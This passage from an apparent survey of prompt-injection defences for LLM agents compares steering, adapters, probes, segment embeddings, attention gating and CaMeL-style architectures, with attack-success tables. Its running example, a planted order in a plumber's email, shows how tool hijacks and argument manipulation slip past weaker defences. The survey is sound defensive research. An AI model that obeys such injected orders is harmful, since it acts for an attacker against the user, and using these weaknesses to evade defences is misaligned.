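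That test uses episodes outside the fitting data. Subtracting the vector from the injected text must make the model follow injections less often, and adding it must make the model follow them more often, with tool calls staying at about their usual rate. When Russinovich added the vector on Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rose from 13.5 to 55.8 per cent. On GLM-4.5-Air it rose from 62 to 83 per cent, and two other models also showed significant increases. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injection in this test, so no increase was possible. The increases are important evidence because damage to the hidden states could easily make a model worse at following an injection but is much less likely to make it better.

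When the agent is in use, the software replaces each tool-result state $h$ at a few chosen layers with

$$h' = \|h\| \, \frac{h - \alpha \sigma \hat{d}}{\|h - \alpha \sigma \hat{d}\|}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fitting data along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The fraction rescales the result to the state's original length, so the edit only rotates the state.

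Suppose a state has only two numbers, one for content and one for "treat this as an instruction", and $\alpha\sigma$ is 4. A token of the injected order at (3, 4) becomes (3, 0) and, after rescaling, (5, 0). An ordinary token at (5, 0) becomes (5, −4) and, after rescaling, about (3.9, −3.1), so the edit also disturbs harmless text. Russinovich accepts this because the defence does not have to detect the attack first, and attackers can try to evade a detector.

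The chosen layers and strengths differ between models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the software edits layers 12, 16 and 20 with a vector that also includes a small component separating user text from tool text. The software never edits the user's request or the tokens the model writes, which are affected only when they attend to the edited states in the cache.

Russinovich tested the defence on a fixed set of 180 AgentDojo cases, with attacks written in advance:

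| Model | Attack success without defence | With CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The defended models kept 93 to 100 per cent of their benign utility. On GPT-OSS-20B, the only attacks that still worked involved delegated authority. In the 141 cases that did not, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 39 per cent to zero.

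The result also held on new material. For Gemma-4-31B, Russinovich built a test from web pages, attack wordings and claims of authority that were not used in fitting or tuning. Tool hijacks fell from 86.5 per cent to none in 52 attempts. In another test, attacks that had already worked in a public competition succeeded in 128 of 2,052 episodes on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and in none with the defence. Argument manipulation was harder to stop, and attackers who searched for new wordings against the defended model found some that worked.

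To test whether the direction mattered, Russinovich compared the fitted direction with random directions of the same size. In 141 episodes, attacks succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time with the fitted direction and 19.1 per cent with a random one. This large difference was not statistically significant (permutation test, p = 0.125) because there were so few random directions. Two of the random directions reduced benign utility more than the fitted one did, so much of the harm to ordinary work seems to come from disturbing the hidden states by that amount in any direction. The main evidence for the fitted direction is the two-way causal test, in which no random direction increased attack success.

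### Semantic Overlays

A constant vector makes the same change to a token of the order as to a token of the account number. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, instead trains small networks that compute a different edit for each hidden state. The harness marks the email's span, and at every layer except the first an adapter adds its output to the states of the marked tokens:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g\, n(h)) \odot W_{\text{in}}\, n(h)\big), \qquad n(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

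The function $n$ scales the state to a standard size. The matrices $W_g$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ each reduce it from 4,096 numbers to 128. The adapter applies the smooth function SiLU to one of the two results and multiplies it by the other, number by number. $W_{\text{out}}$ expands the product back to 4,096 numbers. $W_{\text{out}}$ starts at zero, so the adapters change nothing at the start of training. The model's own weights stay fixed during training, and the model processes a prompt with no marked text exactly as it did without the adapters.

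Penman trained one set of adapters, with 49 million parameters in total, to mean "do not execute instructions in this span". There were three main kinds of training example:

- For a passage containing a planted instruction, the target is the original model's answer to the same passage with the instruction removed.
- For a passage without one, the target is the original model's usual answer, so that marking harmless text should make no difference.
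- Some examples ask the model to copy the marked text exactly. A quarter of these contain strings such as identification codes and API keys, which are easy to get wrong.

The first kind uses a clean run as its trusted reference, but only during training. After training, the only trusted input is the harness's mark. An attacker who controls the entire email cannot add or remove the mark, because the mark is not text. The attacker can still influence the edit, since the adapters compute it from hidden states that depend on the email's words.

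The main tests used the open model Qwen3.5-9B and attacks written without knowledge of the defence. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 12.8 per cent to zero. In a benchmark that places a harmless extra question inside a document, the model answered that question 1.2 per cent of the time, down from 71.7 per cent, but this benchmark resembles the training data. Three others are more independent. TensorTrust contains attacks that people wrote against prompts guarding access to an account, AlpacaFarm inserts an order to print a set phrase, and PIArena hides realistic instructions in passages retrieved to answer a question. Penman also trained several alternatives on the same data:

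| Defence | TensorTrust | AlpacaFarm | PIArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 99.0% | 53.0% |
| Spotlighting | 34.5% | 84.1% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning with special tokens around the data | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One trained vector per layer on the marked span | 13.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| A simpler trained edit (LoReFT) on the marked span | 10.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic Overlays | 6.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

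The simple alternatives did nearly as well as the full adapter, so most of the benefit seems to come from applying a trained edit to exactly the untrusted tokens. The more complex network seems to help mainly on TensorTrust. Fine-tuning was about as secure but damaged performance more. There was no random-direction control like CounterSteer's, but one matters less here because the per-layer vectors already show that a simple trained edit can work.

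The model could still read the edited text. When Penman asked it to quote 500 marked spans, it reproduced every character correctly. The defence also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, where 4.4 per cent of TensorTrust attacks succeeded, compared with 43.2 per cent for Meta-SecAlign on the same base model. Attackers with access to the weights could get past the adapters much more often.

Other experiments by Penman suggest that an edit of this kind can strongly change how a model interprets a text. One overlay meant "this code is Python". When Penman applied it to a program written in Racket and asked for a copy, the model rewrote the program in Python. The overlay overrode the evidence in the text itself, as a defence against a persuasive injection must also do.

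### CachePrune and AGRI

CachePrune makes a much smaller edit. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CachePrune*, work on the cached keys and values and look for the individual numbers, which they call neurons, that push the model towards obeying text in a document. They take eight example prompts with injections and measure how much more likely the model is to begin the attacker's answer than the correct one:

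$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = p(\text{first token of the attacker's answer}) - p(\text{first token of the correct answer})$$

The method then multiplies each neuron's value by the gradient of this difference to estimate the neuron's contribution to the attack. It excludes neurons that also contribute substantially to the correct answer. It sets the selected neurons, at most 0.5 per cent of all neurons, to zero over the untrusted text, and uses the same selection for every later document.

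On a question-answering benchmark, this pruning lowered attack success from 27.9 to 7.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 9.0 to 0.7 per cent for Mistral 7B. More of the pruned neurons were in keys than in values, so Wang and colleagues infer that pruning mostly changes how the model attends to a document and preserves the document's content. The method was less effective on agents. In Russinovich's reimplementation for GPT-OSS-20B, it lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 48.3 to 21.6 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for CounterSteer.

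AGRI, the method in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reads the hidden states but does not edit them. A linear probe is trained to predict whether the latest tool result contains an injection, using the state of a token just before the model begins to write. If the estimated probability exceeds 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections and does the same for the next three turns, but the model still makes the final decision.

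On the hardest AgentDojo settings, AGRI lowered attack success from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 per cent to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Appending a written reminder to every tool result instead gave rates of 18.2 and 0.1 per cent, so AGRI did much better than the reminder on the smaller model but barely better on the larger one. Inserting AGRI's passage into the model's reasoning only when the probe fired did less harm to ordinary tasks than inserting it every time.

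*ARGUS* extends steering to injections in images, video and audio. Like AGRI, it uses a probe to decide when to intervene, according to Russinovich.

### Why detecting an attack does not always stop it

A model's hidden states contain plenty of information about injections. AGRI's probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 across eight models, where guessing scores 0.5. The attacks, tasks and agent instructions in these tests were all absent from the probes' training data. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports that probes can also distinguish a model carrying out its original task from one carrying out an injected task. However, subtracting the direction that a probe has found can fail even when the probe is nearly perfect.

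Suppose that the model's later layers obey an order when the score $u \cdot h$ is high, while the probe detects attacks by calculating $w \cdot h$. If the two scores rise and fall together in the training data, the probe predicts obedience very well. Subtracting $\alpha w$ from the hidden state changes the decision score to

$$u \cdot (h - \alpha w) = u \cdot h - \alpha\,(u \cdot w).$$

If $u$ and $w$ are at right angles, the last term is zero, so the edit lowers the probe's reading without changing the decision.

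Russinovich found two directions that behaved like this. One, which represented prohibition, cleanly separated attacks in new data, but steering along it only reduced attack success from 30.3 to 29.9 per cent. Russinovich concludes that this direction recorded the outcome of the decision without helping to cause it. The other, which separated user text from tool text, affected attacks on GPT-OSS-20B but not on Qwen3-30B.

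The effect of steering also depends on how researchers obtain the direction. An early test of the role-confusion theory used directions taken from role probes and produced no significant change in attack success. A later experiment on GPT-OSS-20B used the average difference between a command's hidden states when it was labelled as the user's words and when it was labelled as tool output. Adding this vector to the command's hidden states raised attack success from near zero to almost 80 per cent, and steering the other way brought it down to nearly zero. This supports a causal role for the user signal in that model, but the null result on Qwen3-30B means developers can't assume the same signal will work in other models.

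Different detectors may also be responding to different events. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of reading a model's internal state, each adapted to the same prompts, and scored successful and failed attacks separately against harmless text. On a Qwen model, a detector trained to recognise the presence of an injection scored 0.898 on failed attacks and 0.637 on successful ones. A detector that measured attention moving away from the user's task showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones.

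A signal that is strongest when attacks fail might partly reflect the model detecting and resisting the injection, so suppressing that signal could make the model less safe. Gupta and Tembey did not test this intervention, but they cite a related finding from Dong and colleagues. In 47 per cent of the 634 turns where Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it, the model's reasoning identified the risk but the model still did not act defensively. In another 31 per cent, its reasoning did not mention the risk.

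*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) concludes that agents which reason before acting decide to follow an injection during the reasoning, not when they read it. Russinovich encountered this problem when adapting CachePrune to such a model. Responses began with the same token whether the attack would succeed or fail, so the method's loss was zero there. The successful and failed responses diverged only 4 to 36 tokens into the reasoning.

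Editing the email's hidden states can still affect a decision that forms later, because the model attends to those states throughout its reasoning. CounterSteer's results on reasoning models suggest that such edits often work against tool hijacks. But the model may copy the attacker's words into its reasoning, and the edit doesn't cover these new tokens. Russinovich observed this mainly in argument manipulation, where the model first quoted the planted sentence and only later adopted the value in it.

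## Building the source of text into the model

Steering vectors and adapters correct a finished model whose own weights don't account for where text came from. Another approach supplies that information during training, so that the model can learn to use a token's source much as it uses the token's position. The harness passes the model a list of tokens and a second list with a number for each token's source, such as 0 for the developer, 1 for the user and 2 for tool results. The attacker's email affects only the first list, so even if it includes a perfect imitation of the user's tag, all its tokens will still have the number 2.

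This is the separate channel that Hines and colleagues, in 2024, saw no easy way to add to existing models. Pant and colleagues call for such a channel and compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, a class of bug in which input overwrites a program's memory. Programmers spent decades adding partial protections before memory-safe languages largely contained that problem. The comparison may be too hopeful for most of the designs below, because the model still has to learn what to do with the labels, even though an attacker can't change them.

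### Labels on the input embeddings

The shallowest design acts where the model looks up the first vector, or embedding, for each token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second vector for the token's source:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token, $h_m$ is its source, and the two $E$s are tables of trained vectors. The source table has four rows, one each for the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, outside data and the model's own output. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, that adds only 16,384 parameters. BERT, an earlier language model, used similar vectors to tell two sentences apart. Unlike delimiters, the segment vectors mark every token of a long document.

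They trained the vectors together with the rest of the model and counted how often the model avoided printing an attacker's word. On a benchmark of fixed indirect injections, this measure improved by up to 15.75 per cent on average. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) later reported less favourable results for six models trained on ordinary instructions with no attacks in the data. On average, segment vectors lowered attack success by at most two percentage points compared with putting special tokens around the data.

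ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding to them. It takes the numbers in each embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the word "forward" is (3, 1). The model receives (3, 1) when the word is in the user's request and (−1, 3) when it is in the email. The two vectors have the same length, and their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so they are at right angles. If "send" is (2, 2), it becomes (−2, 2) in the email. The dot product of "forward" and "send" is 8 in both the request and the email, so the rotation preserves the relationship between the words. The rotation has no trained parameters, but the developer has to fine-tune the model to work with rotated text.

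To measure separation, Zverev and colleagues tested each model with an unrelated instruction placed either among the user's instructions or in the data. Among the cases where the model obeyed the instruction from the user, the score is the share where it ignored the same instruction in the data. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than special tokens, depending on the model. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of fixed injections and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. These are real gains given that the training included no attacks, but 28.1 per cent is still high, and on one test Llama 2 7B became slightly more vulnerable.

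The researchers also trained linear probes to distinguish instructions from data at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. With segment vectors, probe accuracy was perfect at the input but fell in later layers to about the level for the model without them. With ASIDE, accuracy remained higher throughout. To test whether the rotation causes the protection, the researchers removed it from only the injected tokens' embeddings. The model then obeyed the injection almost twice as often, so the rotation accounts for some of the protection.

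These results are all for single prompts with no tools. Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, and found that the adapted model could hardly act as an agent. It completed 9 of 95 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and in 79 of the 95 it never obtained a tool result. One task was to pay a bill stored in a file. The model read the file, but then wrote text resembling a tool call in its answer instead of making the call, so the bill wasn't paid. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo was zero, but this is little evidence of security, because the model could rarely use the tools an attack would need.

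The lack of tool calls in the training data doesn't seem to explain the failure. In a control run on the same kind of data without the rotation, the model completed 64.2 per cent of the tasks. When Shilov and colleagues added the rotation, it completed 8.4 per cent. They tried several other training methods, but none solved the problem. The rotated model also had trouble reading. When asked to summarise an email about marketing videos for a property firm, it described a request about property tax credits. More training on agent tasks might fix this, but ASIDE's results on single prompts may not carry over to agents.

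### Labels at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a label added only at the input would lose its effect deeper in the model. Their method, AIR, adds one at every layer:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

The vector $x_{ij}$ is the state of token $i$ as it enters layer $j$, $k_i$ is the token's privilege level, and $S_j$ is layer $j$'s own table of trained vectors. The three levels are for instructions, data and the model's response. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and AIR adds one more set of vectors after the last, for a total of 33 × 3 × 4,096, or about 0.4 million parameters. Kariyappa and Suh point to a precedent in how models represent word order. Early models added a position signal at the input, while many newer ones add it inside attention at every layer.

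They trained models with delimiters, segment vectors and AIR on the same data, which included injections. Fixed attacks succeeded no more than 1 per cent of the time against any of them, so those tests could not separate the methods. A stronger attack used the model's weights to search for a prefix that would make it print "hacked!". These are the success rates against models trained with DPO, the preference method that SecAlign also uses:

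| Model | Delimiters | Segment vectors | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR did best on every model, but its lead over segment vectors was small on the largest one. Kariyappa and Suh claim no formal guarantee, and they tested only single prompts. Penman's per-layer vectors, which are closely related to AIR, also stopped most fixed attacks. This suggests that labels at every layer can provide much of the protection without retraining the whole model.

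### Heads of Security

Segment vectors, ASIDE and AIR all change a token's representation and leave the attention heads to learn how to respond. Heads of Security (HoS), which Shilov and colleagues released in October 2026, controls the heads directly. It assigns every token to one of three channels:

- The trusted channel contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the model writes.
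- The untrusted channel contains tool results.
- The template channel contains the tags and other tokens that structure the conversation.

The harness can draw the boundary differently, for instance by trusting one tool or marking part of the user's message as untrusted. In tests on web pages, the researchers trusted buttons that visitors could not alter and distrusted posts and comments.

Each head has a separate gate for each pair of channels. If token $i$ is in channel $c_i$ and token $j$ is in channel $c_j$, the attention weight becomes

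$$\tilde a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + \log \sigma(g_{c_i, c_j})\right)$$

The number $g$ is trained, and $\sigma$ turns it into a gate between 0 and 1. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Writing $s$ for the original score,

$$e^{\,s + \log \sigma(g)} = e^{s} \cdot e^{\log \sigma(g)} = \sigma(g)\, e^{s}.$$

Adding $\log \sigma(g)$ to a score therefore multiplies the token's weight by $\sigma(g)$ before the division. The causal mask works the same way but adds minus infinity, which multiplies the weight by zero, whereas $\sigma(g)$ can come close to zero but never reach it.

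Take one head at the point where the assistant is choosing its next action. Suppose the request, the order in the email and the template each count as one token:

| | Request | Order in email | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before division, $e^s$ | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of attention without gates | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Gate, $\sigma(g)$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight after the gate | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
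| Share of attention with gates | 62% | 7% | 31% |

The order loses most of its influence on this head. Another head might specialise in copying account numbers, and training can leave its gate for the email open. HoS can thus let the account number through while reducing the order's influence, which overwriting could not do in the toy model. But the gate only lowers the order's weight by a fixed factor. If an attacker found wording that raised the order's score by 2.3, its weight before the gate would be ten times as large, and its share would rise back to 43 per cent.

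Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and every head has nine gates, one for each pair of channels, for a total of 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 trained values. SecAlign trains 349 million on the same model. Every $g$ starts at 1, so every gate starts at $\sigma(1)$, or 0.731. Multiplying all the attention weights by the same number makes no difference after the division, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did without the gates. Shilov and colleagues then train the gates on SecAlign's pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping the model's own weights fixed.

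In GPT-OSS-20B, heads can assign part of their attention to a "sink", which contributes nothing to the result, so HoS gives the sink its own gates.

### What the trained gates do

When the model processes trusted text, most heads end up paying relatively less attention to untrusted tokens, but a minority pay more. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model notice injections. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any planted instructions, then switched off the gates in one group of heads at a time:

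| Gates switched on | Injections reported |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| Only in heads that turn towards untrusted text | 28.2% |
| Only in heads that turn away from it | 3.6% |
| All | 3.1% |

The second row supports their explanation. The last row shows a drawback of the complete defence, which makes the model much less likely to warn the user that an email contains an attack. The model obeyed fewer than 1 per cent of the injections in every condition, including the one without gates, so the experiment provides little evidence about how each group affects obedience.

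The variation between heads matters for resisting attacks. The researchers replaced the trained gates on GPT-OSS-20B with a single setting for all heads. When this setting cut the weight of untrusted tokens to about a tenth, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time, but the model completed only 50.8 per cent of user tasks while under attack. With the trained gates, the figures were 1.1 and 59.6 per cent. A stronger uniform cut reduced task completion to 22.6 per cent. An agent evidently needs some heads to attend closely to tool results.

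Shilov and colleagues also applied the role probes that Ye and colleagues developed. With HoS, the probes classified tool results as tool text much more reliably, and injected commands scored lower on Userness. This is some evidence that HoS changes how the model represents the source of text, rather than only training it to recognise familiar attacks. The results don't establish that the change in role scores causes the model's resistance to injected commands.

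### Heads of Security on fixed attacks

The researchers trained several versions of HoS and SecAlign on GPT-OSS-20B, varying only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the trained values. The table gives benign utility and attack success on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. For HoS it includes the lowest and highest learning rates:

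| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 23.8% | 58.3% | 38.2% |
| SecAlign | 60.0% | 2.2% | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| ASIDE | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HoS, lowest rate | 65.3% | 3.4% | 55.0% | 8.9% |
| HoS, highest rate | 63.2% | 1.1% | 41.7% | 0.9% |

On AgentDojo, HoS stops nearly all the fixed attacks with little loss of utility. The trade-off is clearer on AgentDyn, where the version that stops nearly every attack completes far fewer ordinary tasks. The same happened with Llama-3.3-70B, where HoS lowered attack success on AgentDyn from 18.5 to 1.4 per cent but also lowered benign utility from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent. SecAlign instead raised benign utility to 41.7 per cent, but 5.4 per cent of attacks succeeded.

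SecAlign did worse than no defence on a set of emails from a public attack competition. The user only wanted a summary, but the SecAlign version of Llama made tool calls in 30 per cent of cases, often with invented recipients and sometimes with the attacker's. Attacks against it succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for the undefended model and none for HoS.

HoS looks like the most promising of these designs for agents because it preserves tool use and holds up comparatively well against attackers trained to defeat it. However, it requires a model with standard attention and does not determine which sources deserve trust. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require the agent to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a software package, and present HoS as one part of a broader defence.

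### The Provenance-Aware Transformer

The Provenance-Aware Transformer, which *Origin Is All You Need* proposed in September 2026, combines labels on the input with a change to attention. It sorts tokens into four "rings": 0 for the developer, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted content. A token $t_i$ in ring $r_i$ enters the model as

$$x_i = E^{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha\, E^{\text{org}}[r_i],$$

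where $\alpha$ is a trained number that can keep the label from fading as the token embeddings grow. Each attention score then receives a bias that depends on the two tokens' rings:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

All heads in all layers share the table $B$, which has 16 trained values. Before the final stage of training, the developers set the bias to a large negative number, $-\delta$, wherever a token in ring 1 or 2 attends to one in ring 3, and set the other values to zero. Including ring 2 prevents user text that comes after the email from picking up the attacker's order and passing it on.

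Across three test sets unlike the training data, fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.03 per cent of the time on models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the same data without the new components left rates between 0.3 and 8.6 per cent. The low rates clearly depend on the bias, because when the researchers set it to zero after training, attack success on Llama rose to between 68 and 90 per cent, far above the original model's rate. A likely reason is that the bias hid the injections during training, so the model did not learn to resist them.

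The bias does not provide the architectural guarantee that the paper claims. A bias of $-\delta$ multiplies a token's weight by $e^{-\delta}$, which is about 1 in 22,000 if $\delta$ is 10, and a high enough attention score can offset this. Training can also change the bias, so the architecture alone doesn't fix its strength. Attackers with access to the weights had low success rates, 1.4 per cent with one method and 1.6 per cent with another, but a guarantee would have kept both at zero. A mask that forbids attention entirely could support a stronger claim.

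The labels used in training raise a more serious problem. In the examples with injections, including the held-out ones from the same dataset, the developers put only the planted instruction in ring 3 and the surrounding document in ring 2. No harness could label the plumber's email that way, because it can identify the sender but not the malicious sentence. Putting the whole email in ring 3 would suppress the account number along with the malicious instruction, while putting it in ring 2 would mean the bias does nothing to stop the attack. The paper concedes that legitimate content in ring 3 is suppressed too, and it suggests finer labels. For a document of mixed content, that suggestion is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the design needs no inspection of the content.

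The near-zero attack rates therefore partly measure how well a model can ignore text that someone has already identified as an injection. The tests did not include agents with tools. The results for HoS give reason to doubt that a single bias for every head would work well for them, since a uniform cut in attention harmed task completion even when the agent could still attend weakly to the tool results.

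### Rennervate

Rennervate uses attention to find the malicious sentence itself. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, leave the model unchanged and train a small detector on its attention weights. For the plumber's email, the process would be:

1. The model starts to respond, and the software records how much attention each head pays from each response token to each token of the email.
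2. The detector combines these numbers across response tokens and heads, giving more weight to those that have proved informative in training. It produces a score for every token of the email.
3. The software averages each token's score with those of its neighbours. In "forward the mailbox", scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 would give "the" an average of 0.7, so the detector would not miss it just because the word is harmless on its own.
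4. The software deletes the tokens that it classifies as injected. If enough of them occur in a row, it also reports an attack.
5. The model carries out the user's task with the cleaned email.

The harness must hold back any tool call from the first response until the check is complete. Unlike a gate, deletion prevents every later layer and reasoning step from attending to the removed text. It also lets the agent finish the task, whereas an ordinary detector would reject the whole email. But a classifier decides what to delete, and it can miss an attack or remove part of the bill. Rennervate uses the harness's labels only to select which text to examine.

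Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 injections to train and test the detector. They report that it outperformed 15 other defences across five models and also worked on two kinds of attack absent from its training. *Origin Is All You Need*, which presents a competing method, reports a less favourable comparison. In its tests on Llama 3 8B, Rennervate missed 0.9 to 11.6 per cent of injections, depending on the dataset. The paper counts every missed injection as a successful attack, although the model might have ignored some of them.

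## Two models, fixed plans and labelled data

Defences inside the model try to stop it from obeying the attacker, while defences in the surrounding software usually assume that it will obey. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on a research paper with the same title, Willison (2025) argues that once a model has read an attacker's tokens, developers should treat all its later output, including tool calls, as under the attacker's control. In the paper itself, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn this into a rule for designers. After an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

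On this view, the risk from the plumber's email depends on which tools and values a model can affect after reading it, not on how the order in it is worded.

### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the task and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them and stores untrusted values as named variables. The plumber's bill would go like this:

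1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls `read_email` and asks the controller to store the result as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and tells the privileged model only that `$VAR1` now exists.
4. The privileged model asks for the account number and the amount in `$VAR1`.
5. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores its two answers as `$VAR2` and `$VAR3`.
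6. The privileged model requests `send_payment($VAR2, $VAR3)`. The controller puts in the real values and makes the payment.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot call `forward_email`. The privileged model refers to the variables by name and never receives their contents.

Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "bill" or "receipt". The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Any answer that could contain free text has to stay hidden, because it could contain another injection.

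Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake leaks untrusted text to the privileged model. An attacker can also use the quarantined model's summary, which appears on the user's screen, to persuade the user to copy private data to a website.

Willison's pattern protects the control flow but not the data flow. He did not notice this gap at the time, and Debenedetti and colleagues pointed it out two years later. An injection can make the quarantined model return a false value, which then goes into a tool call. In the plumber's case, `$VAR2` would hold the attacker's account number, and the privileged model would pass it to `send_payment` without seeing it. The pattern might even make this attack harder to notice, since a planner that could read the email might have flagged the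 sudden change of account.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, to close this gap. It keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program before any tool runs. As Willison explains, the program is in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models already write well. A custom interpreter then runs the program piece by piece, so it can record how each value was made.

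The interpreter attaches a capability label to every value. The label lists the sources the value came from and the readers who may see it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). It only describes the value, unlike a capability token, which is a credential that permits an action. When the program computes one value from others, the new value inherits their sources.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function written in advance. The function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allowed" or "denied" without using a language model.

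The quarantined model's job is easier than the privileged model's, so it can be a smaller model running on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the user's request but none of the emails.

### Tracing the labels through the plumber's bill

For the request to pay the bill, the privileged model might write this program:

```python
email = read_email(sender="plumber")
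bill = query_quarantined_model(
    "Find the account number and the amount due",
    email,
    output_schema=Bill,
)
send_payment(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The labels would develop as follows, if the harness treats an email's sender and recipient as its permitted readers:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `"plumber"` | The user's request | Anyone |
| `email` | The sender, through `read_email` | The user and the plumber |
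| `bill.account` | The email, through the quarantined model | The user and the plumber |
| `bill.amount` | The email, through the quarantined model | The user and the plumber |

The policy for payments decides what happens on the last line. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, summarise the one that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's payment tool. The recipient must come only from the user, and the recipient must be allowed to see every argument of the call. In simplified form:

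```python
def payment_policy(recipient, amount):
    if not is_trusted(recipient):
        return Denied("The recipient does not come from the user.")
    if not may_read(recipient, [recipient, amount]):
        return Denied("The recipient may not see these values.")
    return Allowed()
```

The sources of `bill.account` include the email, so the first test fails and the payment isn't made. This stops payment to a forged account number, but also payment of the honest plumber's bill, because both have the same label. Xiang and colleagues use almost the same case, a request to pay the bill from a certain email address, as an example of an overly strict policy. The software can ask the user to approve the payment, but users who see many requests tend to approve them without reading.

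The user could instead put the plumber's account number in the request. The recipient then comes from a trusted source and the payment goes through. But the amount still comes from the email, and the policy has no rule about its source, so an injection could change 180 euros to 1,800. Xiang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a request to pay a friend back for flowers, where the agent looks up the price on the web and a planted sentence raises it. Requiring the amount to come from the user too would prevent this, but the user would have to type in everything on the bill and the assistant would have no reason to read it.

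The three kinds of attack therefore meet different parts of the system:

| What the attacker tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack: forward the mailbox | Stopped | The program has no call to `forward_email`, and the email cannot add one |
| Argument manipulation: change the account | Stopped unless the user approves it | The policy requires a recipient that comes from the user |
| Argument manipulation: change the amount | Succeeds if the recipient is trusted | The policy does not check the amount's source |
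| Delegated authority: "do what the email says" | Stopped, but the task fails too | The privileged model cannot plan steps it has not read |

With delegated authority, the planner could guess what requests the email might contain and write a branch for each. The email's content would then determine which branch runs, and only the policies could stop an attacker from using the tools in that branch.

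CaMeL's policies look at one call at a time, when the program reaches it. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the entire program before it starts. It translates the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of every point the program can reach and every step between them. A model checker then tests rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{payment} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big),$$

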